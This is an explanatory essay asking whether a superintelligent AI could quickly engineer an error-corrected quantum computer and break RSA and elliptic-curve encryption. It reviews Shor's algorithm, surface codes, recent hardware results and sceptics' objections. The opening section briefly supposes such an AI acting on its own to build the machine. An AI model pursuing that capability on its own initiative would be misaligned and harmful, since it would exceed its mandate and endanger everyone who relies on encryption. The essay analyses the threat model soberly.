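# Could a superintelligent AI build an error-corrected quantum computer and break the world's encryption?

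## The argument and the background it needs

Public-key cryptography lets two parties who have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line, and it lets anyone check who signed a message. Online banking, messaging apps, software updates and most of the web depend on it. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer break the two most common forms, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. A quantum computer computes with the quantum states of atoms, circuits or particles of light. To break keys in real use, it would have to correct errors as it ran and be much larger than any machine publicly known today.

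The worry is that a superintelligent AI system could bring the machine about quickly, while the world still relied on the cryptography it breaks. Spelled out, that is an argument with four premises:

1. Only engineering stands in the way of a large fault-tolerant quantum computer, meaning one that can compute for as long as a task needs because it corrects errors faster than they accumulate.
2. A superintelligent system could do that engineering far faster than people could.
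3. The finished machine would break cryptography in real use.
4. The world would still depend on that cryptography when the machine arrived, so the damage would be severe.

The conclusion requires all four premises. If each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is about 41% likely. The premises can also fail for unrelated reasons. Some unknown physical effect might rule out large quantum computers, however intelligent the AI is, or browsers, banks and software makers might already have moved to other encryption methods, leaving little for the machine to break. The technical part of the argument is the same whether the AI acts on its own or builds the machine for a company or a government.

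For this argument, a superintelligent system is an AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly all intellectual work, including research and engineering. This definition is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. In *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, Grabowska and Gunia (2024) quote his 1998 definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and a similar one from 2014. Both definitions cover only thinking and don't include a chip factory, a stock of lasers or a faster way to cool a refrigerator to near absolute zero, so the argument depends heavily on how far thinking can substitute for those things.

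### Who puts the argument forward

People assert this argument more often than they support it. ForkLog's *Experts Warn of Accelerated Quantum Threat Due to AI* reports two typical remarks from the cryptocurrency business. Alex Pruden, head of the company Project Eleven, says that machine learning already helps to optimise error correction, and Ilya Polosukhin, a co-founder of the blockchain project NEAR, says that AI has been speeding up scientific research for several years. In *Countdown to Q-day*, a post on an engineering blog, Bhalekar and Thakur call generative AI an accelerant and describe its combination with quantum computing as "capable of breaking today's encryption". AI does help with parts of the work, but improving one component might shorten the whole project by a month or by a decade, and these remarks don't indicate which.

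Grover, Haile and colleagues (2026) come closest to working out the case in detail, in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies*. TLS 1.3 is the protocol that secures most connections between a browser and a website. They split progress toward a quantum computer that can break encryption into the number of qubits, the accuracy of operations, the efficiency of the error-correcting code and the speed of the ordinary software that interprets the error measurements. Their attack forecasts use two exponential curves, one for hardware and one for software, and the growth of the software curve depends on artificial general intelligence. Under their scenarios, the risk to RSA passes 50% between 2030 and 2032.

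The model assumes that AI will accelerate progress, so those dates show what would follow from a speed-up but aren't evidence that one will happen. Grover and colleagues are fairly open about this. They present the model as a tool for others to recalibrate, and they disclose that all of them have some affiliation with EnQuanta, a company that sells quantum-resistant cryptographic products.

The individual premises have stronger support than the argument that combines them. The physicist John Preskill recalls in his keynote *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (Quantum Frontiers) that by late 1996 theorists had firmly established that a noisy quantum computer can efficiently simulate a perfect one, provided the noise is not too strong or too strongly correlated. This convinced him and many colleagues that people could eventually build powerful fault-tolerant machines, a claim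 about possibility that includes no date.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a general case for rapid progress. They think it more likely than not that, once AI matches human research effort, the world will see a century of technological progress within a decade, even after allowing for experiments that can't be sped up. Their estimate is an average over all technology, and they note that a few fast fields could raise the average while others made no progress. It therefore doesn't settle whether quantum hardware would be one of the fast fields. An older version of the argument comes from Bostrom. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* calls it the "standard" argument, in which an AI does its own research on better AI and ends up with abilities that no human institution can match.

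Ostrovsky (2026), in *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'*, quotes Bas Westerbaan, a researcher at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare: "Almost every system in the world becomes vulnerable altogether to a quantum attacker." The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, however, wrote in *The morality of quantum computing* that a full-scale machine would give code-breakers a "temporary advantage". That advantage would fade as defenders changed their methods.

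Writers on superintelligence have more often asked the reverse question, whether quantum computers would help create it. Grabowska and Gunia reject that idea, which they trace to Bostrom's 1998 paper. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mantas Mazeika asked what a superintelligence could do with a quantum computer, and said that few people were discussing the question.

### Keys, encryption and signatures

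When a browser connects to a bank, symmetric cryptography protects most of the traffic. Both sides hold the same secret key, and a cipher such as AES uses it to scramble and unscramble the data. Symmetric ciphers are fast, but their practical weakness is that two strangers must get the same key without sending it over a line that others may be listening to.

Key agreement solves this. In one classic version, both sides work with remainders after division by a number such as 17 (written "modulo 17"), and both know the starting number, 3. The browser picks a secret number, 6, raises 3 to that power and sends the remainder, 15. The bank picks 7 and sends 11. The browser then raises 11 to the power 6 and gets the remainder 8, and the bank raises 15 to the power 7 and also gets 8. Both now have the same key, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper has seen 3, 17, 15 and 11, and could work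 out the key by finding which power of 3 leaves the remainder 15. Finding that power is called the discrete logarithm problem.

With 17, anyone can try every power in a minute. With numbers hundreds of digits long, raising to a power is still quick, but every known way of recovering the power from the remainder takes impractically long on an ordinary computer. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the same kind of problem but uses points on a curve instead of remainders, which makes recovering the power harder for a given key length. 256-bit numbers are therefore enough for P-256, the curve used by a large share of web certificates.

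A digital signature, by contrast, proves who issued a document or a piece of software and that nobody has altered it since. A small example shows how RSA, the oldest widely used method, does this. The signer picks two primes, 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, along with the exponent 3. The signer keeps a second exponent, 27, private. The two exponents undo each other because their product, 81, is one more than a multiple of 40, which is (5 − 1) × (11 − 1). To sign the message "2" (in practice a short digest of the document), the signer raises 2 to the power 27 and divides by 55, keeping the remainder, 18, as the signature. Anyone can check it using only the public numbers, by cubing 18 to get 5,832 and dividing by 55, which leaves a remainder of 2, the original message.

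A forger needs the 27, and the obvious way to find it is to factor 55, use the factors to get the 40, and then calculate the 27 from that. Real RSA keys commonly use a product of 2,048 bits, about 617 decimal digits. A computer can multiply two primes of half that length in a moment, but nobody knows how to recover them from the product in any useful time without a quantum computer. RSA can also encrypt messages by using the exponents in the opposite order, so anyone who factors the product can read the owner's messages and sign in the owner's name.

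Mathematicians have not proved that either problem is hard. In 1977 the inventors of RSA published a challenge to factor a 129-digit number, which they expected to take longer than the age of the universe. Volunteers with ordinary computers factored it in 1994. In a comment under his *Will you heed my warnings NOW?*, Aaronson calls every cryptographic hardness assumption "ultimately a leap of faith", but adds that decades of failure by excellent mathematicians must be some evidence of hardness.

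The replacements require the same faith. Post-quantum cryptography uses public-key methods that run on ordinary computers but rest on other problems, for which nobody has published an efficient quantum attack. The US standards institute NIST issued its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption* (2026) cites Cloudflare's figure that 73% of human traffic on its network already uses post-quantum encryption. It also reports that on November 30 the AI company Anthropic announced an algorithm that had lowered its long-term confidence in two of those standards. Web traffic has moved quickly, but it is the easiest part of the change. Grover and colleagues point out that web connections use short-lived keys and negotiate their algorithms afresh, whereas keys for signing firmware may have to stay trusted for more than a decade.

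### What a quantum computer does

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. The state of a qubit, the quantum version of a bit, is a pair of numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, and the probability of each result is the squared size of its amplitude. A qubit is in superposition when both amplitudes are nonzero.

Unlike the probabilities for a coin hidden under a hand, amplitudes can be negative or complex numbers, so they can cancel. For example, a standard operation called the Hadamard gate turns a qubit in state 0 into an even superposition. Measuring the qubit at that point gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the gate is instead applied a second time without measuring, two routes lead to the result 1, with amplitudes +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel. The two routes to 0 have amplitudes of +1/2 each, which add up to 1, so the qubit comes out as 0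 every time, whereas a second coin toss would leave the result random. Physicists call this combining of amplitudes interference, and quantum algorithms are largely ways of arranging it.

A group of *n* qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of zeros and ones. Popular accounts misinterpret this. The News International's *What is Q-day?* says that a quantum computer evaluates many computations at once and can therefore solve any problem very quickly. The idea is memorable. In a comment under Aaronson's *Before we start on quantum*, a software developer with 35 years' experience says he began explaining quantum circuits to a colleague, who finished his sentence by saying that they run all possibilities in parallel.

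A quantum computer can hold a superposition over every candidate factor of an RSA number, but measuring it yields one candidate at random, which is no better than guessing. The computer gains something only where a problem has structure that lets the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers reinforce each other, and for most problems nobody knows how to arrange that. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) notes that the gain for plain searching is believed to be only a square root, so a search through a million possibilities takes on the order of a thousand steps. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) compares quantum computers to graphics cards, specialised devices that do worse than ordinary computers at most everyday tasks.

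### Shor's algorithm on the number 15

Factoring has the right kind of structure, though it isn't obvious. To factor 15, we can start with a smaller number that shares no factor with it, such as 7, and divide its successive powers by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat. The length of this cycle, 4, is called the period.

Dividing 7⁴ by 15 leaves a remainder of 1, so 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It factors as (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50. Since 15 divides this product but neither 48 nor 50 alone, each must share a factor greater than 1 with 15. Taking the greatest common divisor of 15 with 48 and then with 50 gives 3 and 5, the two prime factors of 15.

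Some starting numbers fail. With 14, the period is 2, the two pieces are 13 and 15, and the common divisors are 1 and 15, which are useless. An odd period also fails, because there is no half-way power to split on. For an RSA number, at least half the choices work, so a few attempts are usually enough.

Only the period-finding step needs the quantum computer. An ordinary computer can pick the 7, find the common divisors with Euclid's algorithm and check the answer by multiplying. But it can't find the period for a 617-digit number in reasonable time, because that period may itself be hundreds of digits long.

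In the quantum step, the machine puts a register of qubits into an even superposition of exponents, here 0 to 15, and computes the matching remainders of powers of 7 in a second register. Suppose a measurement of the second register gives 4. The first register then holds only the exponents that produce 4, which are 2, 6, 10 and 14. They lie one period apart, but measuring now would give just one of them and not the spacing. So the machine first applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes cancel everywhere except at 0, 4, 8 and 12, the multiples of 16 divided by the period. A reading of 12 gives 12/16 = 3/4, whose denominator is the period. A reading of 4 works too. A reading of 8 reduces to 1/2 and suggests a period of 2, which a quick check rules out, and a reading of 0 gives no information. In either of those cases, the machine repeats the procedure. Much the same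 procedure finds discrete logarithms, so elliptic-curve cryptography is as vulnerable as RSA.

According to Cloudflare, 15 is the largest number that anyone has factored on a quantum computer without cheating. Sceptics often cite this as a reason for doubt. Aaronson answers that one might as well have dismissed the Manhattan Project in 1944 because it hadn't yet produced even a tiny nuclear explosion. Cloudflare adds that even conservative estimates put less than three years between the first quantum computer to beat ordinary ones at factoring and one that breaks real keys. They seem right at least that the factoring record is a poor measure of progress, since it would stay flat for most of the way to a working machine.

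Noise keeps the record at 15. Stray heat, imperfect control pulses and even cosmic rays disturb the amplitudes, so the cancellations that the algorithm relies on are no longer exact. Preskill puts the error rate of good superconducting machines at close to one in a thousand per two-qubit operation, while the applications he has in mind need billions or trillions of such operations. At that rate, a computation of a billion steps would have about a million errors. The proposed solution is quantum error correction, which spreads each unit of information over many qubits.

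## How quantum error correction works and what has been demonstrated

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing several copies and comparing them. This doesn't work for qubits, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, and reading a qubit to check for errors destroys its superposition. Quantum error correction avoids both problems by measuring how qubits relate to each other without reading their individual values.

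Three ordinary bits are enough to show the idea. Suppose 111 stands for a stored 1, and noise flips the middle bit to give 101. Parity checks, which test only whether neighbouring bits match, show that the first and second bits differ and that the second and third differ, which points to the middle bit. If the stored value had been 0, the same fault would have turned 000 into 010, and the checks would have given the same results. The checks therefore locate the error without revealing the data.

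### How a surface code stores one logical qubit

The surface code is the usual choice for superconducting chips, because it needs only a flat grid in which each qubit interacts with its nearest neighbours. The data qubits jointly hold one logical qubit, meaning one reliable qubit encoded across many physical ones. Between them sit measure qubits, which carry out the parity checks. The machine repeats the following cycle for as long as the logical qubit has to last:

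1. Each measure qubit interacts with the two or four data qubits around it, and the electronics then read it out. The result gives the parity of that group and nothing about any single member.
2. Half of the checks look for bit flips, which turn 0 into 1. The other half look for phase flips, which change the sign of an amplitude and would spoil the cancellations in Shor's algorithm.
3. An ordinary computer compares the results with those of the previous cycle. Readings can be wrong too. A result that changes and then changes back probably came from a misreading, while a lasting change suggests a fault in a data qubit.
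4. A program called the decoder takes the pattern of changes, across the grid and over time, and infers which errors most likely occurred.
5. Software records the correction. It seldom needs to touch the qubits, because it can keep track of which values have flipped and reinterpret later measurements accordingly.

Real noise often disturbs a qubit slightly rather than flipping it. A badly tuned control pulse, for instance, might rotate the qubit a little too far. But measuring the parity checks turns each small deviation into either a discrete error or no error, as Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind explain in *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025). The decoder then only has to correct discrete errors.

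Some combinations of errors still defeat error correction. One flipped data qubit in the middle of the grid changes the two checks beside it. A line of flipped qubits changes only the checks at its ends, and a line running from one edge of the grid to the opposite edge changes none, although it alters the logical qubit. The length of the shortest such line is the code distance. On a distance-7 grid, seven errors in such a line go undetected, but four of them can be enough to alter the logical qubit, because they change the same checks as errors on the other three qubits would. Three errors are more likely than four, so the decoder flips those other three qubits, which completes the line.

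### What reliability costs

A code of distance *d* therefore fails when about (*d* + 1)/2 errors fall in line. If each physical operation goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance of that is roughly proportional to *p* raised to the same power. This gives an approximate law for the logical error rate per cycle:

logical error rate ≈ A × (*p* / threshold)^((*d* + 1)/2)

A is a constant, and the threshold is the physical error rate at which extra qubits stop helping. Raising the distance by 2 adds one to the exponent, which divides the logical error rate by the ratio of the threshold to *p*, called Lambda. When *p* is above the threshold, Lambda is less than 1 and a larger grid has a higher logical error rate than a smaller one, because it adds faults faster than the decoder can remove them. Simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013)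 put the threshold between about 0.5% and 1.1% per gate, depending on the assumptions. Good superconducting chips have a two-qubit error rate of about 0.1%, well below that range, but idling, measurement and stray interactions between qubits add errors that use up much of the margin.

A grid of distance *d* has *d*² data qubits and *d*² − 1 measure qubits, or 2*d*² − 1 in all.

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) definitively showed, for the first time, a processor working below the threshold, using a chip called Willow. The distance-7 code used 101 of the chip's 105 qubits: 49 data qubits, 48 measure qubits and 4 extra qubits for clearing stray excitations. Each step from distance 3 to 5 to 7 cut the logical error rate by an average factor of 2.14, reaching 0.143% per cycle at distance 7, or about one error in 700 cycles.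 The logical qubit also lasted 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit.

To reach one error in a trillion cycles, Willow's error rate of 0.143% per cycle would have to fall by a factor of 1.43 billion. Each increase of 2 in the code distance divides the error rate by Lambda, which is 2.14 for Willow, so this would take 28 increases. The distance would rise from 7 to 63, and the logical qubit would need 2 × 63² − 1 = 7,937 physical qubits. If Lambda were 10 from distance 7 onward, ten increases would be enough, giving distance 27 and 1,457 physical qubits. Better hardware would also lower the error rate at distance 7, so even this estimate is too high. If Lambda were 10 at every step from the start, distance 21 and 881 physical qubits would be enough.

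So a modest gain in qubit quality can replace a very large number of qubits. In Google's example, halving the physical error rate would make a distance-27 logical qubit about 10,000 times as reliable. These calculations assume that the scaling law holds far beyond the distances anyone has tested, and Google's longest runs, on a simpler code, hit unexplained bursts of errors about once an hour.

An error rate of one in a trillion cycles is also less demanding than it sounds. At Willow's 1.1 microseconds per cycle, a logical qubit with that rate would average one error about every 13 days, and a machine with a thousand of them would have an error roughly every 18 minutes.

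### What a computer needs beyond a stored qubit

A memory experiment prepares a logical qubit, runs the checks for a while and then reads the qubit out. To compute, the machine also has to change logical qubits without exposing them to errors. The main method on a surface-code chip is lattice surgery. Each logical qubit occupies its own patch of the grid. The machine joins two patches by switching on new checks across the gap between them, which measures a shared parity of the two logical qubits, and then splits the patches by switching those checks off. A sequence of these joins and splits performs a CNOT, the basic two-qubit gate, which flips the second qubit if the first is 1. Machines that can move their atoms have a quicker method. They pair up two blocks qubit by qubit and apply the same physical gate to every pair.

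These methods supply only the Clifford gates, which include the CNOT and Hadamard gates. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates, so these gates alone can't give Shor's algorithm its advantage. The algorithm also needs T gates, several of which are used to build a Toffoli gate, the three-qubit operation that dominates code-breaking computations.

The surface code has no direct way to perform a T gate. The machine prepares a separate qubit in a particular superposition, called a magic state, and uses it up to carry out one T gate on the data. New magic states are too noisy, so the machine must purify them. Distillation turns many noisy magic states into a few cleaner ones. Cultivation, a newer method, starts with a magic state in a small code, checks it repeatedly, discards any attempt that fails, and enlarges the code around the states that pass.

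Google said this task previously threatened to take up to 95% of a quantum computer's resources, according to EconoTimes' *Google says quantum technique cuts errors roughly 40-fold on Willow*. Rosenfeld and Gidney announced in *Bringing the magic* (October 2026) that cultivation works on Google's hardware. A good magic state is only an input to a computation, which needs a steady supply of them.

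Using a magic state involves a measurement, and its corrected result determines whether the machine must apply another gate. The decoder therefore has to finish while the computation is running. If it processes checks more slowly than they arrive, the backlog can make the running time grow exponentially. In 2024 Google's team ran a real-time decoder on a distance-5 code for up to a million cycles, or 1.1 seconds. It returned its result an average of 63 microseconds after the last measurement. Its error rate was 0.35% per cycle, compared with 0.27% for a slower decoder run on the same data afterwards. The team did not feed the real-time results back into a logical circuit.

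An atom used as a qubit can also escape from its trap, and any type of qubit can leak, meaning it slips out of the two states used for 0 and 1 into another state. Gates that involve a leaked qubit then spread errors to its neighbours. The machine has to restore or replace such qubits without stopping, and it has to keep its controls in tune. Operators usually correct drifting controls by halting the machine to recalibrate it, which the Google and DeepMind team says is incompatible with algorithms that must run for days or months. The team tested a learning program that retunes the controls while the checks run, though only in short repeated experiments.

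Finally, all of this has to keep working through a very long sequence of operations. Preskill says in his Quantum Frontiers keynote that today's machines can run thousands of two-qubit gates without error correction.

### Superconducting circuits

Superconducting chips are fast, completing an error-correction cycle in about a microsecond. The best surface-code memory is a distance-7 code that Google and DeepMind ran on the Willow chip in 2025. Its logical error rate was 0.077% per cycle, about half the rate of the year before.

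In 2026 several groups moved from storing logical qubits to operating on them, and the results were much weaker. In *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a full set of Clifford gates on distance-3 patches of a 107-qubit chip in China. Their CNOT took six cycles and had an average fidelity of 64%, where 100% is a perfect gate. Their Hadamard gate reached 85%. Part of the loss came from preparing and reading out the test states, and the team kept every run, including those with detected errors. The experiment showed that the gates work as designed, but the physical gates on such chips are far better than these encoded ones.

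IBM's hardware did better on a related task. In *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026), Harper, Kolesnikow and colleagues used a 120-qubit chip on which distance-3 and distance-5 codes had less than 1% error per cycle. They entangled two logical qubits with a fidelity above 93%, and teleported states and gates among three logical qubits with fidelities of 78% to 93%. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reported a separate experiment on the same chip, in which logical errors fell as the code distance grew, at least on selected patches.

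Researchers have also injected magic states into logical qubits on these chips to perform gates outside the Clifford family. *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (2026) reports a fidelity of 94% for this in a distance-3 code, counting only the runs in which the checks found no error. In memory tests, the same logical qubits had error rates of about 3% to 4% per cycle, even after the researchers rejected runs with leakage.

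The largest logical circuit is IBM's. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a team from IBM and the University of Chicago used 70 logical qubits to run 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates. Encoding cut the error rate to about a tenth of the physical rate. If the physical rate was near the usual one error per 1,000 operations, the encoded circuit had about one per 10,000. That is low enough for the sampling problem the team chose, but far too high for factoring. Rojas calls the machine error-corrected, but the term "logical qubit" is also used for codes that only detect errors, so the count of 70 doesn't establish that the same design could run for longer.

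### Trapped ions

The most reliable logical qubits are on Helios, Quantinuum's machine with 98 barium ions. Helios can bring any two ions together, so its codes aren't limited to interactions between neighbouring qubits on a grid. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the colour code, a relative of the surface code. The error rates per cycle were 0.055% at distance 3, 0.0038% at distance 5 and 0.0005% at distance 7, which gives a Lambda of about 12. The distance-7 rate is more than a hundred times lower than Willow's best.

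It also depends on only 3 logical failures, in 29,000 runs that each stored the distance-7 qubit for 20 cycles. The error bar runs from 3 to 9 errors per million cycles. That is still a large improvement, and the error rate fell steadily across the three distances, so a lucky run is an unlikely explanation.

If the trend continued, seven more divisions by 12 would bring the error rate from five per million to the target of one in a trillion. That would require distance 21 and, with the layout the team used, 661 physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with 7,937 for Willow. Quantinuum itself projects 100 logical qubits of this quality from about 30,000 physical qubits, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity*. That projection seems to leave out the measure qubits. Quantinuum's press release (2026) likewise gives 37 physical qubits for the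 distance-7 code, whereas the experiment used 73.

Lavasani and colleagues also ran random sequences of up to 209 Clifford gates on two logical qubits. At distance 5, the error rate was 0.007% per gate, against 0.095% for the same gates on bare ions. A month earlier, *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a denser code that fits two logical qubits into 20 data qubits. Its memory error was 0.0046% per cycle, and its Clifford gates had an error rate of 0.028%. The team also linked this code to a surface-code patch with high fidelity. They plan to use this link to bring in magic states, but they did not inject any.

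The physicist Steven Flammia, who wasn't involved in the colour-code work, called it impressive but said it isn't yet known whether errors stay this low in more complex operations, The Vanguard USA reports. Lavasani and colleagues decoded the data after the experiment, and they name magic states of matching quality and a full circuit with real-time decoding as the next steps. On an older Quantinuum machine, researchers had already applied corrections during a run, while teleporting a logical qubit between small distance-3 codes, according to the review *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026).

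Helios is also small and slow. With 98 ions, it has room for only one distance-7 logical qubit. The team's neural-network decoders took up to half a millisecond per cycle, about a tenth of the time the machine took to produce the checks. A cycle must therefore last several milliseconds, thousands of times longer than on Willow. Quantinuum says its first universal fault-tolerant machine will be available by 2029.

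### Neutral atoms

Neutral-atom machines hold uncharged atoms in focused laser beams. They are the largest of the three types, and Preskill notes that arrays with thousands of physical qubits already exist. Like ion traps, they can rearrange their atoms. But their gates are less accurate, a cycle takes about a millisecond, and atoms are lost during long circuits, so the machines need a continuous supply of new ones.

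Repeated error correction came later on neutral atoms than on the other hardware. Tech Times' *Atom Computing Runs First Multi-Round Error Correction on Neutral-Atom Quantum Chip* (2026) describes an experiment by Atom Computing on the toric code, a version of the surface code whose opposite edges are joined. Logical errors fell as the company added physical qubits, the same basic result achieved on Willow in 2024.

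The larger logical-qubit counts come from codes that detect errors without correcting them. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) describes 30 logical qubits that the company Infleqtion encoded in 80 atoms with a distance-2 code. Such a code can reveal that an error has happened but not where, so researchers usually discard the run. An earlier processor from the company QuEra, with 48 logical qubits, also relied on detection. Discarding runs works for short circuits, but if each step had a 1% chance of a detected error, only about one run in 23,000 would survive 1,000 steps, and breaking encryption takes many millions of steps.

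By late 2026, quantum computers of all types had between a hundred and a few thousand physical qubits. Progress on each requirement for sustained computation was as follows.

| Requirement | Status | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Logical errors fall as the code grows | Shown on all three hardware types | Lambda of 2.14 on Willow (Google Quantum AI and collaborators) and about 12 on Helios (Lavasani and colleagues); toric code on neutral atoms (Tech Times) |
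| Clifford gates on logical qubits that beat the physical gates | Shown on trapped ions | 0.007% error per gate at distance 5 (Lavasani and colleagues) |
| Good magic states, in quantity | Shown in part | Cultivation on Google's hardware (Rosenfeld and Gidney), but no steady supply feeding a large computation |
| Real-time decoding | Shown in part | A million cycles at distance 5, without feedback into a logical circuit (Google Quantum AI and collaborators) |
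| Restoring or replacing lost qubits during a run | Shown in part | Laser pulses recover leaked ions (Lavasani and colleagues); reloading of neutral atoms needs further work (Quantum Frontiers) |
| A complete gate set whose errors fall as the code grows | Not shown | Named as the next step by Lavasani and colleagues |
| Millions of logical operations without failure | Not shown | Largest circuit: 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates (Rojas) |
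| One error in a trillion cycles | Not shown | Best memory: about five errors in a million cycles (Lavasani and colleagues) |

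## Whether only engineering remains

People who call a large quantum computer "just an engineering problem" may mean any of three things:

- No known law of physics forbids the machine.
- A known design would work if someone built it.
- A builder with enough money and time would succeed without having to discover anything new.

There is strong evidence that no known law of physics forbids the machine. There is also a known design, but it works only if hundreds of thousands of qubits perform as well together as about a hundred do today. The claim that only money and time are needed goes beyond the evidence, because the best chips have had errors that their makers couldn't explain, and nobody knows which type of qubit will scale.

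Google researchers Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) describe one such design in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. They estimate that fewer than half a million physical qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic curve. The qubits sit in a flat grid, each linked to four neighbours, with about one error per 1,000 operations. Google's existing chips already have roughly these properties, on a smaller scale. Other designs need only about 100,000 qubits, but they link each qubit to seven or ten others, some of them far away, and nobody has demonstrated such links on a superconducting chip. Babbush and colleagues therefore think the larger machine is probably easier to build.

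The researchers who designed the code-breaking circuit kept it secret but published a cryptographic proof that its main arithmetic step has the size they claim and gives correct results on 9,000 random inputs. This proof supports the software half of the design. The case that the hardware would work at full size comes from the threshold theorem.

### The threshold theorem and its conditions

Without error correction, a computation of a billion operations needs an error rate of roughly one in a billion per operation, and a longer computation needs a lower rate still. Most physicists and computer scientists think hardware can't keep improving like that, according to the mathematician Gil Kalai, a long-standing sceptic of quantum computing. Kalai (2026), in *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States*, nonetheless calls the threshold theorem a landmark, because it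 removes the requirement. The theorem, which dates from the 1990s, says that a quantum computer can run for as long as a task needs with a fixed physical error rate, provided that four conditions hold:

1. The error rate is below a certain constant, the threshold.
2. Errors are sufficiently local in space and time, so the chance that many qubits fail together falls quickly as the number of qubits rises.
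3. The machine has a steady supply of fresh qubits in a known state.
4. Ordinary computers can process the error measurements fast enough.

The extra cost is modest, because the logical error rate falls so quickly as the code distance grows.

The dispute is over whether real machines meet these conditions. In *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, Aaronson says that, given the known laws of physics, it would be "shocking and revolutionary" if scalable quantum computing turned out to be impossible. The philosopher Amit Hagar replied in the comments that this assumes quantum theory guarantees the theorem's noise conditions. He wants people to check them. Hagar is right that whether the conditions hold is a separate question, and experiments now give at least a partial answer for each.

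**Error rate.** Google's Willow chip and Quantinuum's Helios both run below the threshold on small codes. These results count against Kalai's argument in *The Argument against Quantum Computers* (2019) that the main obstacle was that nobody could reduce noise far enough to reach the threshold. He still distrusts the experimental record. In 2026 he wrote that he saw no conclusive evidence for a much easier feat, drawing 500,000 reasonably accurate samples from a random circuit on 20 qubits without help from ordinary computation. But his detailed criticisms concern Google's 2019 data, and to save his 2019 argument they would have to extend to Quantinuum's results, which come from a different type of hardware.

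**Locality** is the condition with the weakest support. The unexplained hourly bursts of errors in Google's longest runs occur about once every 3 billion cycles. A bigger code doesn't help against a burst that covers the whole code, so the logical error rate stops falling. Three billion cycles is still about 300 times short of a trillion, and the gap widens with the size of the machine. If every logical qubit suffered one such burst an hour, a machine with 1,200 of them would suffer one every three seconds, during a computation that Babbush and colleagues expect to last about 20 minutes.

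Cosmic rays are one known cause of correlated errors, and shielding or a different chip layout might deal with them. Error bursts of unknown origin are harder to plan for. They are a good reason to doubt that only money and time are missing, though they don't show that the machine is impossible.

**Fresh qubits.** In error correction, parity checks move disorder out of the data qubits and into the measure qubits, which the machine then has to reset or replace. Kalai reports that the physicists Robert Alicki, Daniel Lidar and Paolo Zanardi argued that three standard assumptions might contradict one another: fast gates, a constant supply of cold fresh qubits, and surroundings that keep no memory of past interactions. Kalai adds that this didn't convince most of the field and that there are substantial counterarguments. Google's million-cycle run reused its measure qubits throughout, which is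 some evidence against the objection, but it lasted only about a thousandth of the time an attack would take.

Babbush and colleagues assume that the classical control system reacts to each measurement within 10 microseconds. Their faster circuit, with 70 million Toffoli gates, then takes about 18 minutes. The same computation would take nearly two hours at 63 microseconds, the time Google's 2024 decoder took on a much smaller code than an attack would need. A decoder that responds slowly but keeps up with the incoming checks therefore delays the attack without preventing it.

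### Kalai on correlated noise

Kalai's best-known objection, first made in 2006, is that noise in real machines will always break the locality condition. The objection concerns entangled qubits, whose joint state cannot be described one qubit at a time.

He starts from the idea that any physical process that entangles two qubits exposes both to shared noise. He conjectures that whenever two physical qubits are entangled, a single event has some probability of scrambling both. He expects this probability to be about as high as the rate of such errors in an ordinary two-qubit gate, even if the two qubits never interacted directly.

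A chain of three qubits shows how Kalai's view differs from the usual one. One gate acts on qubits 1 and 2, another on qubits 2 and 3, and measuring qubit 2 then leaves qubits 1 and 3 entangled. Suppose each gate has a 0.5% chance of scrambling the pair it acts on. If the gates fail independently, qubits 1 and 3 are scrambled together only when both gates fail, which happens 0.0025% of the time. Kalai predicts a figure near 0.5%, about 200 times as high.

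He next argues that error-correcting codes entangle very many qubits, so shared errors would affect most pairs in the machine. He then proves, in a simplified model, that if pairs share errors, many qubits must sometimes fail together. At a shared error rate of 0.5%, at least a quarter of the qubits in a large machine would fail together in about 0.1% of cycles, however large the machine was. On a machine as fast as Willow, that would happen about 1,000 times a second, which no code could survive. *The Role of Correlated Noise in Quantum Computing* (2011), a review of the question, agreed that if Kalai's conjecture is correct, the existing threshold theorems don't apply to realistic noise.

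Preskill's statement of the theorem, in his Quantum Frontiers keynote, already allows for some correlation between errors. Kalai accepts that versions of the theorem cover long-range noise, but says they cover many weak interactions and not the strong shared errors he has in mind. So the question is whether such errors exist. Craig Gidney of Google used a simulator to show Kalai a four-qubit example in which Kalai's conjecture contradicts the standard models of independent errors. The conjecture therefore needs another source of correlation, and Kalai doesn't identify one. He describes the conjecture as a constraint on whatever the true noise turns out to be, and says he never considered it, by itself, a reason to change one's mind about quantum computers.

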